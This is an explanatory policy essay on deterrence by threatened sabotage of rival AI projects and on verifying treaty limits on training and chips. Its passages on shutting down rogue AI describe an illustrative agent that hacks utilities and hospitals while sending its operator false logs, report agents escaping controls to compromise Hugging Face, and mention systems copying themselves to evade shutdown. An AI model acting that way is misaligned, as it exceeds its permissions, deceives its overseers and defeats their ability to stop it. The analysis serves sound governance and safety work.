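# Verification for Mutual Vulnerability and Verification for AI Limits

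## Why rival states would want to see inside each other's AI projects

Governments that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) have reason to want information about one another's projects for both deterrence and arms control. If each side can see and disable the other's largest projects, neither can expect to get away with using AI to dominate the other. Deterrence transparency is information that keeps projects visible and open to attack in this way. If two governments agreed to cap or ban some kind of AI development, each would also want evidence that the other was complying. Limit verification is the gathering and judging of that evidence. Much of the thinking about both comes from the nuclear age, when the United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other's missiles to target them and, later, also to count them under treaties.

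Suppose an inspector visits a data center and reports that it holds 100,000 AI chips. A military planner who reads the report learns where a good part of the rival's computing power is and how useful a strike there would be. An official checking compliance with a treaty adds the 100,000 to the counts from other sites and compares the sum with the permitted total. Although the planner does not care whether the total is legal and the official does not need to know which cable feeds the building, both use the same report, and its writer cannot be sure who will read it.

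### Training runs, chips and data centers

These projects build large AI models, such as those behind chatbots and software agents. A model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set in a training run. A computer feeds the model a batch of examples, measures how far its outputs are from the correct ones, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A large run repeats these steps with new batches for weeks or months.

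Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a language model, a common rule of thumb puts the total at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Producing the output takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out the correction takes about four more. GPT-3, a model that OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The word "compute" covers both this quantity of calculation and the chips that perform it.

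AI chips are processors that carry out enormous numbers of such operations side by side. Nvidia's H100, the chip that leading developers competed to buy in 2023, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision usual in training. Real runs achieve perhaps 40% of that, since chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If the inspector's 100,000 chips were H100s, then in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they would perform

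100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

about a thousand times the total for GPT-3. Anyone who knows the number and type of chips at a site can do this sum and estimate the largest model a project could train there in a season. The count does not reveal what the chips are doing. The same machines can train a new model or answer questions from the customers of an old one.

A site of this size is hard to hide because satellites can photograph its substations and cooling plant. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that, so 100,000 H100s need about 140 megawatts, the average consumption of more than 100,000 American homes. The chips also have to pool their results after every training step, and slow connections would leave them idle, so developers have mostly put the chips for a large run in one building or campus.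 Large runs may not stay this concentrated. Google spread the training of its first Gemini model over several data centers in 2023, and as engineers get better at linking distant sites, developers will depend less on a single large one.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips with uranium, the material states could control to restrict the spread of nuclear weapons. The comparison works for the chips but much less well for the models trained on them. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026), and tests of what a model can do are imprecise, so an observer can count every chip correctly and still misjudge the resulting model.

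### Superintelligence and the two fears

Governments might consider attacking one another's data centers because they fear superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Rendall and colleagues describe an earlier milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They report that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few believe it is already here.

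The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI systems took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Its owner makes 10,000 copies and has them design the next generation, which designs the one after. If the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the work AI coding agents already do for AI developers may be an early stage of this loop. They also give the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change an economy.

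The first state to build superintelligence might use its lead to dominate the others. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a lesser form of dominance, in which the leader has something like a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's infrastructure in one attack but leave its nuclear deterrent intact. They also describe a "strategic monopoly", in which the leader could disable its rivals' nuclear forces too, perhaps by locating their missile submarines or building a defense that stops every missile. Experts disagree about whether any of this is possible. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them, and others who expect espionage to erase any lead. But governments may act on a perceived danger even if they are wrong about it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United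 States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

The other fear is loss of control. An AI that outthinks its makers might pursue ends they did not choose and resist their attempts to correct it. If people set off AI-run research at full speed with today's safeguards, Hendrycks and colleagues write, losing control is "highly likely and the default". This judgment is hard to check because, as they point out, nobody can run repeated large-scale trials of the later stages without risking the disaster itself. They expect competition to make officials less careful. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, but leaders in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

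Even a government that trusts a rival's intentions has reason to inspect its AI projects, because the rival's engineers could lose control of a system. Inspection might also reassure the government. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If American officials could confirm this for themselves, they would have less reason to hurry and less excuse for taking risks of their own.

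### Deterrence and agreed limits

Deterrence means discouraging an action by convincing the other side that it would lose more than it gained. In the nuclear form, mutual assured destruction (MAD), the United States and the Soviet Union each built forces during the Cold War, especially missile submarines, that could survive a surprise attack and destroy the attacker in return. Striking first would have been suicidal no matter how much damage it did, so neither government had to rely on the other's goodwill. Strategists call this condition mutual vulnerability, meaning that each side can disable what the other values and neither can prevent it. It requires some openness, because a force can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an AI counterpart called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to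 sabotage them.

An agreed limit requires verification and enforcement as well as monitoring. Monitoring is collecting evidence, by satellite, by inspectors or from sales records. Verification is judging from that evidence whether a state is complying with a particular rule. Enforcement is what the other states do about a breach. Suppose a treaty allows a country 500,000 AI chips. Inspectors count 100,000 at each of five sites, and a satellite picture shows a sixth building with heavy cooling equipment. All of this is monitoring. Verification is deciding whether the sixth building holds AI chips, which would put the country over its limit, or ordinary servers, which would not. If it is judged to hold AI chips, the other parties may demand access, impose trade penalties, leave the treaty or threaten something worse.

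People often use "verification" to mean both checking compliance with an agreement and enforcing it, which hides where the agreement is weak. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium on AI development on two grounds. They argue that without means of verification a treaty would be "toothless", because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. They also argue that states will break treaties if no threat of force backs them. Better inspections could address the first objection but not the second, which concerns enforcement and would remain even if every inspector's report were perfect.

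A state that relies on deterrence also monitors its rival and must decide what the evidence means. But it judges that evidence by its own sense of danger, and the two sides have no shared text to appeal to when they disagree.

### Diplomacy as of December 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have announced no agreement to monitor each other's AI projects and no joint limit on training or chips. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, but the summit ended "without a formal AI agreement", according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology. The two governments promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round due in November. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries,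 according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026), an Associated Press report that found no major breakthroughs.

The American name for the talks is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which match closely except that the Chinese one has "AI" where the American one has "SI". Neither passage is about a machine that surpasses humans at nearly everything.

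A hotline could matter a great deal if a model escaped its developer's control and one government wanted to warn the other, but it carries only what the sender chooses to send and gives neither government a way to look for itself. On November 10 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US-China dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the talks had not yet taken place, and public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump's own position is also unclear. In early October, only days after the summit, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety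 and announced a voluntary accord among the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The pledge covers the use of AI in war and does not limit its development. Counting chips would not help verify it, because a chip count cannot show whether a commander or a program ordered a strike. The two also met jointly with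 Russia's President Putin that day. That meeting produced general language on nuclear risks but no detailed arms-control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump's Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026). The next Trump–Xi meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The United States restricts Chinese compute through unilateral export controls. AsiaOne reported that the Commerce Department tightened them again in mid-November to also cover chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities rent computing power. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that sees its lead this way has little reason to accept an equal cap.

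Mutual restraint and bans remain proposals. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, is the rational choice for each state. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The statement binds no government. MAIM is also a proposal, although Hendrycks and colleagues contend that it already describes the position of the AI powers. That could be true without a treaty, because the claim depends only on what states can see and sabotage.

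## Transparency meant to keep AI projects visible and open to attack

Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM is already in force because a leading AI project is hard to hide and hard to protect. A government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to disable the project before it is finished, whether it fears that the rival will become dominant or lose control of the AI. A state seeking dominance would foresee this, expect to lose its investment, and hesitate to start.

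In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that the proposal differs from MAD, which rests on retaliation. Under MAIM, a state acts first, against a project that has not yet harmed it. MAIM therefore requires much more information. A state can tell that a nuclear weapon has exploded without sending inspectors, but a government trying to prevent a superintelligence has to judge what unfinished software will be able to do.

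### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a capable state could disrupt a leading AI project today, for three reasons. The hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. A developer could fix some of this, but it would have to spend time and money that its competitors could put into better models. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could interfere during construction.

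David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to advanced AI development, doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), Abecassis points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. The chips also belong to different operators in different places, so an attack would probably miss many of them. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have affected. Abecassis also describes two tabletop exercises, which Abecassis admits are a small sample, where the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects and both kept advancing, but more slowly.

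Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is useful. A rival that presses on has to divert resources into protecting itself, and they hope only to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement. This is a more modest claim than the comparison with MAD suggests. Nuclear retaliation would have destroyed a government's country, while sabotage of a training run may set a state back a few months. A state that expects its AI project to bring world dominance could accept that delay. Its rivals would then have to threaten something more valuable than the project, and Abecassis thinks this would make uncontrolled escalation much more likely.

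### Keeping the threats predictable

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last on its own, so they want governments to clarify an escalation ladder, a sequence of responses from mild to severe. It starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centers to wider hostilities. If both sides know the order, the victim of a minor cyberattack is less likely to mistake it for the start of a war and has a chance to back down.

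Covert sabotage is poorly suited to deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack, because the risk of losing the project is enough to deter, but sabotage that nobody notices can't warn anyone. Rendall and colleagues add that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already weakened it, so both sides would expect to win. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that MAIM also works only if the people who matter already believe in it, and that there may always be someone "who doesn't get the word".

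Another stabilizing measure is an understanding that neither side will harden its data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues take the idea from the ABM Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their missile defenses. They think even a rumor of fortification could cause alarm. If a rival kept hardening its data centers despite warnings and milder interference, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat that as confirmation of hostile intent. An outside observer would often struggle to apply this test, because AI companies have good reasons to tighten security against criminals, and the same precautions keep out foreign saboteurs.

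Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building large data centers in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that a strike would not endanger a city. This might save many lives. It would also make a strike easier to consider, which strengthens the threat but increases the temptation to act on a doubtful report.

Some developers are choosing remote sites for commercial reasons. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes a 7.6-gigawatt data center that Amazon is developing in West Texas and a Microsoft project of about 2 gigawatts 30 miles away. Both would generate their own electricity from gas, while utilities are slow to connect large customers. If each chip needed as much power as in the earlier example of 100,000 H100s, Amazon's site could run more than five million chips. A foreign analyst could easily find such a site, but might interpret its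 private power plant as hardening against attack.

Inspections, by contrast, are meant to distinguish destabilizing projects from ordinary services, so that nobody attacks a building that only runs public chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day do some of the inspecting without exposing a company's secrets, and they expect governments to gain access by threatening sabotage. Abecassis finds this circular. A government that needs inspections to learn which projects are dangerous can't convincingly threaten to attack those projects, yet it would get the inspections only after the threat had worked. It could instead threaten ordinary data centers or targets unrelated to AI, but a rival would have good reason to resist that as blackmail. Espionage partly solves the problem, because a government that already knows about a rival's largest sites can threaten those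 and ask for inspections to find out what they are used for.

Hendrycks and colleagues sort these tools by whether states act alone or together. A state acting alone can gather information through espionage and disable a project through sabotage, while states acting together can use verification and shared off-switches for the same purposes. "Verification" has a looser meaning here than in arms control, because the states may not have agreed on any limit for inspectors to check.

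### What a deterring government has to find out

A government relying on MAIM needs to know where its rival's largest projects are. Satellites can locate the buildings but can't always show who is using them, and public records may not provide the missing information, even in an open society. Sattler (2026) writes in *To Build a Reliable and Affordable Grid, We Need Better Data* that energy planners in the United States lack basic data on the number, size and location of data centers. Some owners conceal planned sites for security or to hide their plans from competitors.

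The government must then work out what the chips are for. Hendrycks and Khoja say it should above all try to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. From the outside, a building running thousands of AI agents doing research may look much like one running thousands of customer-service agents.

Progress is even harder to judge. Abecassis notes that AI takes over research work gradually, so a rival could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Even developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and a foreign government would be guessing with much less information. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its main training, by training it further or by connecting it to software that lets it act on its own.

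The government would also need to know whether the projects remain vulnerable. If the owner has moved work underground, spread it over more sites or tightened its security, the government's plans might change even if the project has not grown. The end of training changes those plans too. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run a finished system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. An intelligence service that had watched one campus for a year might lose track of the model within a week of the end of training.

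Hidden sites matter to a deterring government only if they are big enough. A secret site with 5,000 H100s would need 1,800 days, nearly five years, to do the computation that the 100,000 H100s in the earlier example did in 90 days. The government could tolerate several such sites as long as its rival could not link them together. But if researchers found a way to train an equally good model with a twentieth of the computation, one secret site could finish in 90 days, and the government would have to reconsider.

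The date of a discovery often matters more than an exact count. To stop a training run, a government has to recognize it, decide what to do and act before the run ends:

recognition time + decision time + action time < length of the run.

Suppose the run lasts 90 days, and the government takes 30 days to recognize it, 20 to decide and 10 to act, which leaves 30 days to spare. If its analysts have undercounted and the site holds 110,000 chips, the run will end about eight days sooner and the government will still be in time. But if they take 70 days to recognize the run, the government will be ten days late even with a perfect count. A site on the scale of Amazon's in Texas, with five million H100s, could complete the same run in less than two days. Developers would more likely use so many chips for much larger runs, but a government that waited for training to begin could still have very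 little warning. It would do better to watch the site's construction, which takes far longer.

Time also affects how often a false alarm leads to an attack. For example, a government might consider a rival's dominance 20 times as bad as the consequences of attacking, and believe that an attack would certainly succeed. If it had to decide today, it would minimize expected harm by attacking whenever the chance that the project was a real bid for dominance exceeded one in 20. At that threshold, 19 out of 20 attacks would hit a project that was not a bid for dominance. With two months to decide, the government could wait for better evidence and might learn that the suspicious building was serving customers. These figures are invented, but a government that thinks its survival is at stake will have a low threshold, so weak evidence may be enough to make it attack.

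### Arnold's four observability problems

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either the United States or China could observe the other well enough for deterrence to work. His article, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. He argues that chips, computing power and data centers are visible but may be poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm, a new model architecture or a way of learning more from the same data could matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold proposes that intelligence services also track algorithms, talent and energy. Satellites cannot detect an algorithm, so most of this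 extra information would have to come from people or stolen documents.

The next problem Arnold raises is that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before its rivals understood what had happened. In the fastest version, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014, an AI would go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. A government that suspected this was about to happen could wait for clearer evidence and risk being too late, or attack and risk starting a war over a false alarm. Its rival, knowing this, might strike first. Arnold calls the result a "preemptive spiral", in which each side attacks because it expects the other to.

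The work is also spread out. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, with more in Europe, and many of them have several sites. China may find it easier to watch these laboratories than the United States does to watch Chinese ones, because Western companies have poor security and open societies are easier to spy in. American analysts can study the models that Chinese firms release openly, but they would have more trouble getting inside the firms, which have close ties to the state. So even if two rivals were equally vulnerable to sabotage, one could know less about the other's projects and would have to guess more in a crisis.

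Finally, spying can itself cause conflict. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also steal the methods for building it, and the rival can't know which the spy was after. During the Cold War the superpowers tolerated some of each other's espionage, but Arnold notes that botched missions sometimes brought them close to escalation. A state that fears sabotage also has a motive to pretend it is further behind than it is, and a rival that expects this won't be reassured by honest evidence of slow progress.

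Arnold worries about mistakes in both directions. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was only preparing a nationwide cloud service. Or they might miss a new architecture and do nothing until China had won.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence. Governments would fear one another's projects even if no one had proposed MAIM, and without talks or inspections they would know even less about those projects. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They also say that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

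This is a good answer to anyone who prefers an unrestrained race. It is a weaker argument that threats of sabotage would work when governments have a poor view of each other's AI projects. The more stable forms of MAIM that Hendrycks and Khoja favor also include the verification whose absence worries Arnold. There are alternatives to both MAIM and a race. Abecassis would move the red line back to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can monitor more easily, though this would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any deterrence regime of this kind to be temporary because hardware and algorithms will keep improving.

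### Off-switches and the power supply

American law is an obstacle to a shared off-switch that would cut an AI system's electricity, though the method sounds simpler than espionage or sabotage. Colgan and colleagues, writing for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, found that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. The rules for the electricity grid do not provide for disconnecting an industrial customer at once because its computers are harming people far away. A court might eventually order it, but Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) notes that the system could have copied itself elsewhere by then.

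Even a prompt and lawful order might fail, because data centers can keep running on backup power, as they did in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. Officials would also have to locate the system, and some AI agents seem able to move to other machines faster than anyone could detect them and issue an order.

Colgan and colleagues treat cutting the power as the last of six steps, each of which can go wrong. The operator may not notice a problem, or may revoke the system's passwords without knowing that it has created others. The developer may shut down its own copies while others run on machines it does not control. The owner of the data center may refuse to act or be impossible to reach. Officials could then try to compel network companies to disconnect the site, but they would fail if they missed even one connection.

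Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with a mid-sized firm that adapts a licensed model into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and sends the firm false logs so that its monitoring doesn't reveal the break-ins. The developer of the original model has no control over the adapted version. They deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilization.

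Technology companies are working on other ways to stop a system. The most capable systems run on many machines at once, so there is "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). OpenAI wants fully automatic shutdown procedures for severe cases, after its agents escaped their intended controls and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. DW reported in July 2026 that an American proposal for a "kill switch" would have companies disable or slow several technical processes. In both cases the company would operate the switch, and a foreign government would have no say.

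The Brown findings concern American law and models already in use, so they do not settle whether two governments could build a shared switch for training runs. A run on one known campus is easier to locate than an escaped agent. Congress could pass a law for the purpose, and the two governments could install equipment that did not depend on the public grid, which sites like those in West Texas would require. Under present law, though, an American president who promised to shut down a data center at China's request could not be sure of doing it in time. The two governments would also have to agree beforehand on what would justify using the switch, and by then they would have written much of an agreed limit.

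## Verification meant to confirm a cap or a ban on AI training

An agreement could limit the size of a training run, the chips a state may hold or group together, or an activity such as building superintelligence. Negotiators will choose mainly based on which limit they think would make their country safer. The choice also determines what a verifier has to prove, and some limits are much harder to verify than others.

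### What each limit obliges a verifier to prove

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP but lets a state own as many chips as it likes. Counting chips then can't show compliance. The verifier has to find out what the chips computed, since the 100,000 H100s in the earlier example could reach the cap in about three days. It also has to add up all the training done on the same model, because a developer could stop a run just below the cap, save the model and resume training a month later under another name.

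A cap on chips is simpler to verify because the verifier counts the chips and does not need to know what they are used for. The difficulty is showing that the count is complete. If the cap applies to groups of chips, inspectors also have to check which chips have fast connections to one another.

A ban on building superintelligence is the hardest to verify. Researchers could work towards superintelligence for years with small experiments before they needed a large cluster, and nobody can test in advance whether a project will produce it. A treaty would probably have to ban steps towards superintelligence that inspectors can observe, such as large training runs and certain kinds of research.

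*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, covers only large-scale activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Under its scheme, owners and users of such chips first declare what they have and what they used it for. The verifier must then check that the declared work took place as claimed and followed the rules, that the known data centers did no other large-scale work, and that the state has no hidden data centers.

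A state that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centers, the state will build a hidden data center. Spending money to make declarations more reliable would then do very little for the treaty.

### Checking the declared work

Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer gives them the training code, the data and copies of the model saved at intervals, with safeguards to protect the developer's secrets. The inspectors pick a saved copy at random, run the declared code on the declared data from that point, and compare the result with the next saved copy. The two should match closely but may not be identical, because chips working in parallel do not always round numbers in the same way.

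This does not require repeating the whole run. If a fraction f of the stretches is false and inspectors repeat n of them, the chance of catching at least one false stretch is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With 1,000 stretches, 50 of them false, repeating 60 gives a 95% chance of exposing the lie for about 6% of the original computation.

The formula assumes that a false stretch always fails the test. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might forge saved copies that pass, and they list detecting such forgeries as an open problem. Inspectors would also need computers that both sides trust. The inspecting side would supply and operate the chips, while the developer would control what information left the building. These clusters had not yet been built when the paper appeared in July 2025.

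Once inspectors believe the declaration, checking it against a cap on run size takes only arithmetic. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the cap of 10²⁵. A rule about what a model can do would require testing the model itself.

Chips might eventually do much of the verification by signing a record of the code and data they process. These records would give the most direct view of what a chip had done, but they would depend on security features that attackers have often defeated. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security module made by Intel. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing just four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

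### Accounting for every chip in a known data center

Inspectors could start counting chips at declared sites at once, since the main requirement is permission to enter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report for MIRI, describes a low-tech method in which inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave.

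Inspectors can then compare the declared work with the site's capacity. In 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for 190 million, the other 26 million might be idle time, repairs or a secret training run. At the speed assumed earlier, they would be enough for about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This gap would not matter under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, because any secret run that fitted into it would be within the limit. Under a cap of 10²⁵, it could hide a run four times the limit. If the cap were 10²⁴, a forbidden run could fit into 0.3% of the site's chip-hours, so inspectors would have to account for nearly all of them.

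Power meters could narrow the gap. Inspectors would look for chips that drew more electricity than the declared work needed, or for declared work that took suspiciously long. Devices on the network could sample the data passing between chips to check whether it matched the declaration. Baker and colleagues expect such outside measurements to leave sizeable margins of error, even after engineers have solved the remaining problems. A sensor on every chip would mean making and installing millions of devices, while one per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

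To avoid some of this accounting, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A group could still run an existing model for customers, because text answers take up little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. Engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. The owner could no longer train large models there, so the method suits a ban better than a generous cap.

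### Looking for hidden data centers

The most promising way to rule out hidden data centers is to track chips from the factory until their destruction. Inspectors would record new chips at the factory and check random samples at each later stage, a procedure known as verifying the chain of custody. This is plausible because the supply chain depends on so few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the processors' finest features.

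Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. Tracking would work best for chips made after an agreement, because older chips are already scattered and some have been smuggled. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and one million H100s have been smuggled into China. Even the lower figure would be enough to fill the data center in the earlier example.

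Chips could also report where they are. A chip would reply to messages from servers in known places, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip took 10 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. An owner who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart think existing chips would need better protection against this.

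Whistleblower programs need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them ready to implement. Large projects involve many people who could report a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 200 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them would report it. With 20 people, the chance would fall to 18%. A government would also choose loyal staff and watch them, so the true chances could be much lower, and they will shrink further as AI systems take over the work of engineers.

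Satellite images are only a supplement in this scheme. They can help inspectors find a suspicious building, but a state could put its chips underground or inside what looks like another kind of facility. Hiding them this way would require more builders and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues conclude that interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence could give some assurance with little preparation. They also conclude that a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until these are much further developed and tested.

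In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask which part of verification would fail first if a violation came to require fewer chips. (GPUs are chips such as the H100.) They divide verification into three tasks: controlling chips that are already monitored, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They find that the search for hidden chips is likely to fail first, because the smaller a data center is, the more it looks like an ordinary building. Eight earlier proposals had given most attention to the first task.

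By one estimate, satellites can reliably find data centers with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, meaning any mix of chips with the combined speed of 10,000 H100s. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets. A data center with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container.

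The figure of 10,000 is based on a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed the four below that size. Four sites are very little evidence about where detection fails. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller data centers, and a state might be able to conceal a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten say that concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out.

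Sales records provide another check. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, though it had identified the buildings housing only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough but very high ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

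Their analysis covers technical feasibility but not legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles. It also leaves out whether states could use consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors instead of AI chips, what should happen after inspectors find a violation, and how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement. The last omission matters most for a treaty between rivals, because an American agency might account for every chip in the United States and still have no way to convince Beijing that it had.

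### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have written the most complete proposal for a ban. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which the group thinks might take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto decisions of its technical body.

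The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the total for GPT-3. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would have been illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep running existing models but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

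The draft would also control chips to enforce these limits. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared and monitored facilities. Each country would also have to give the technical body a register of these chips and update it at least every 90 days. Owners would have to announce transfers two weeks ahead and could not destroy even a broken chip without supervision. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

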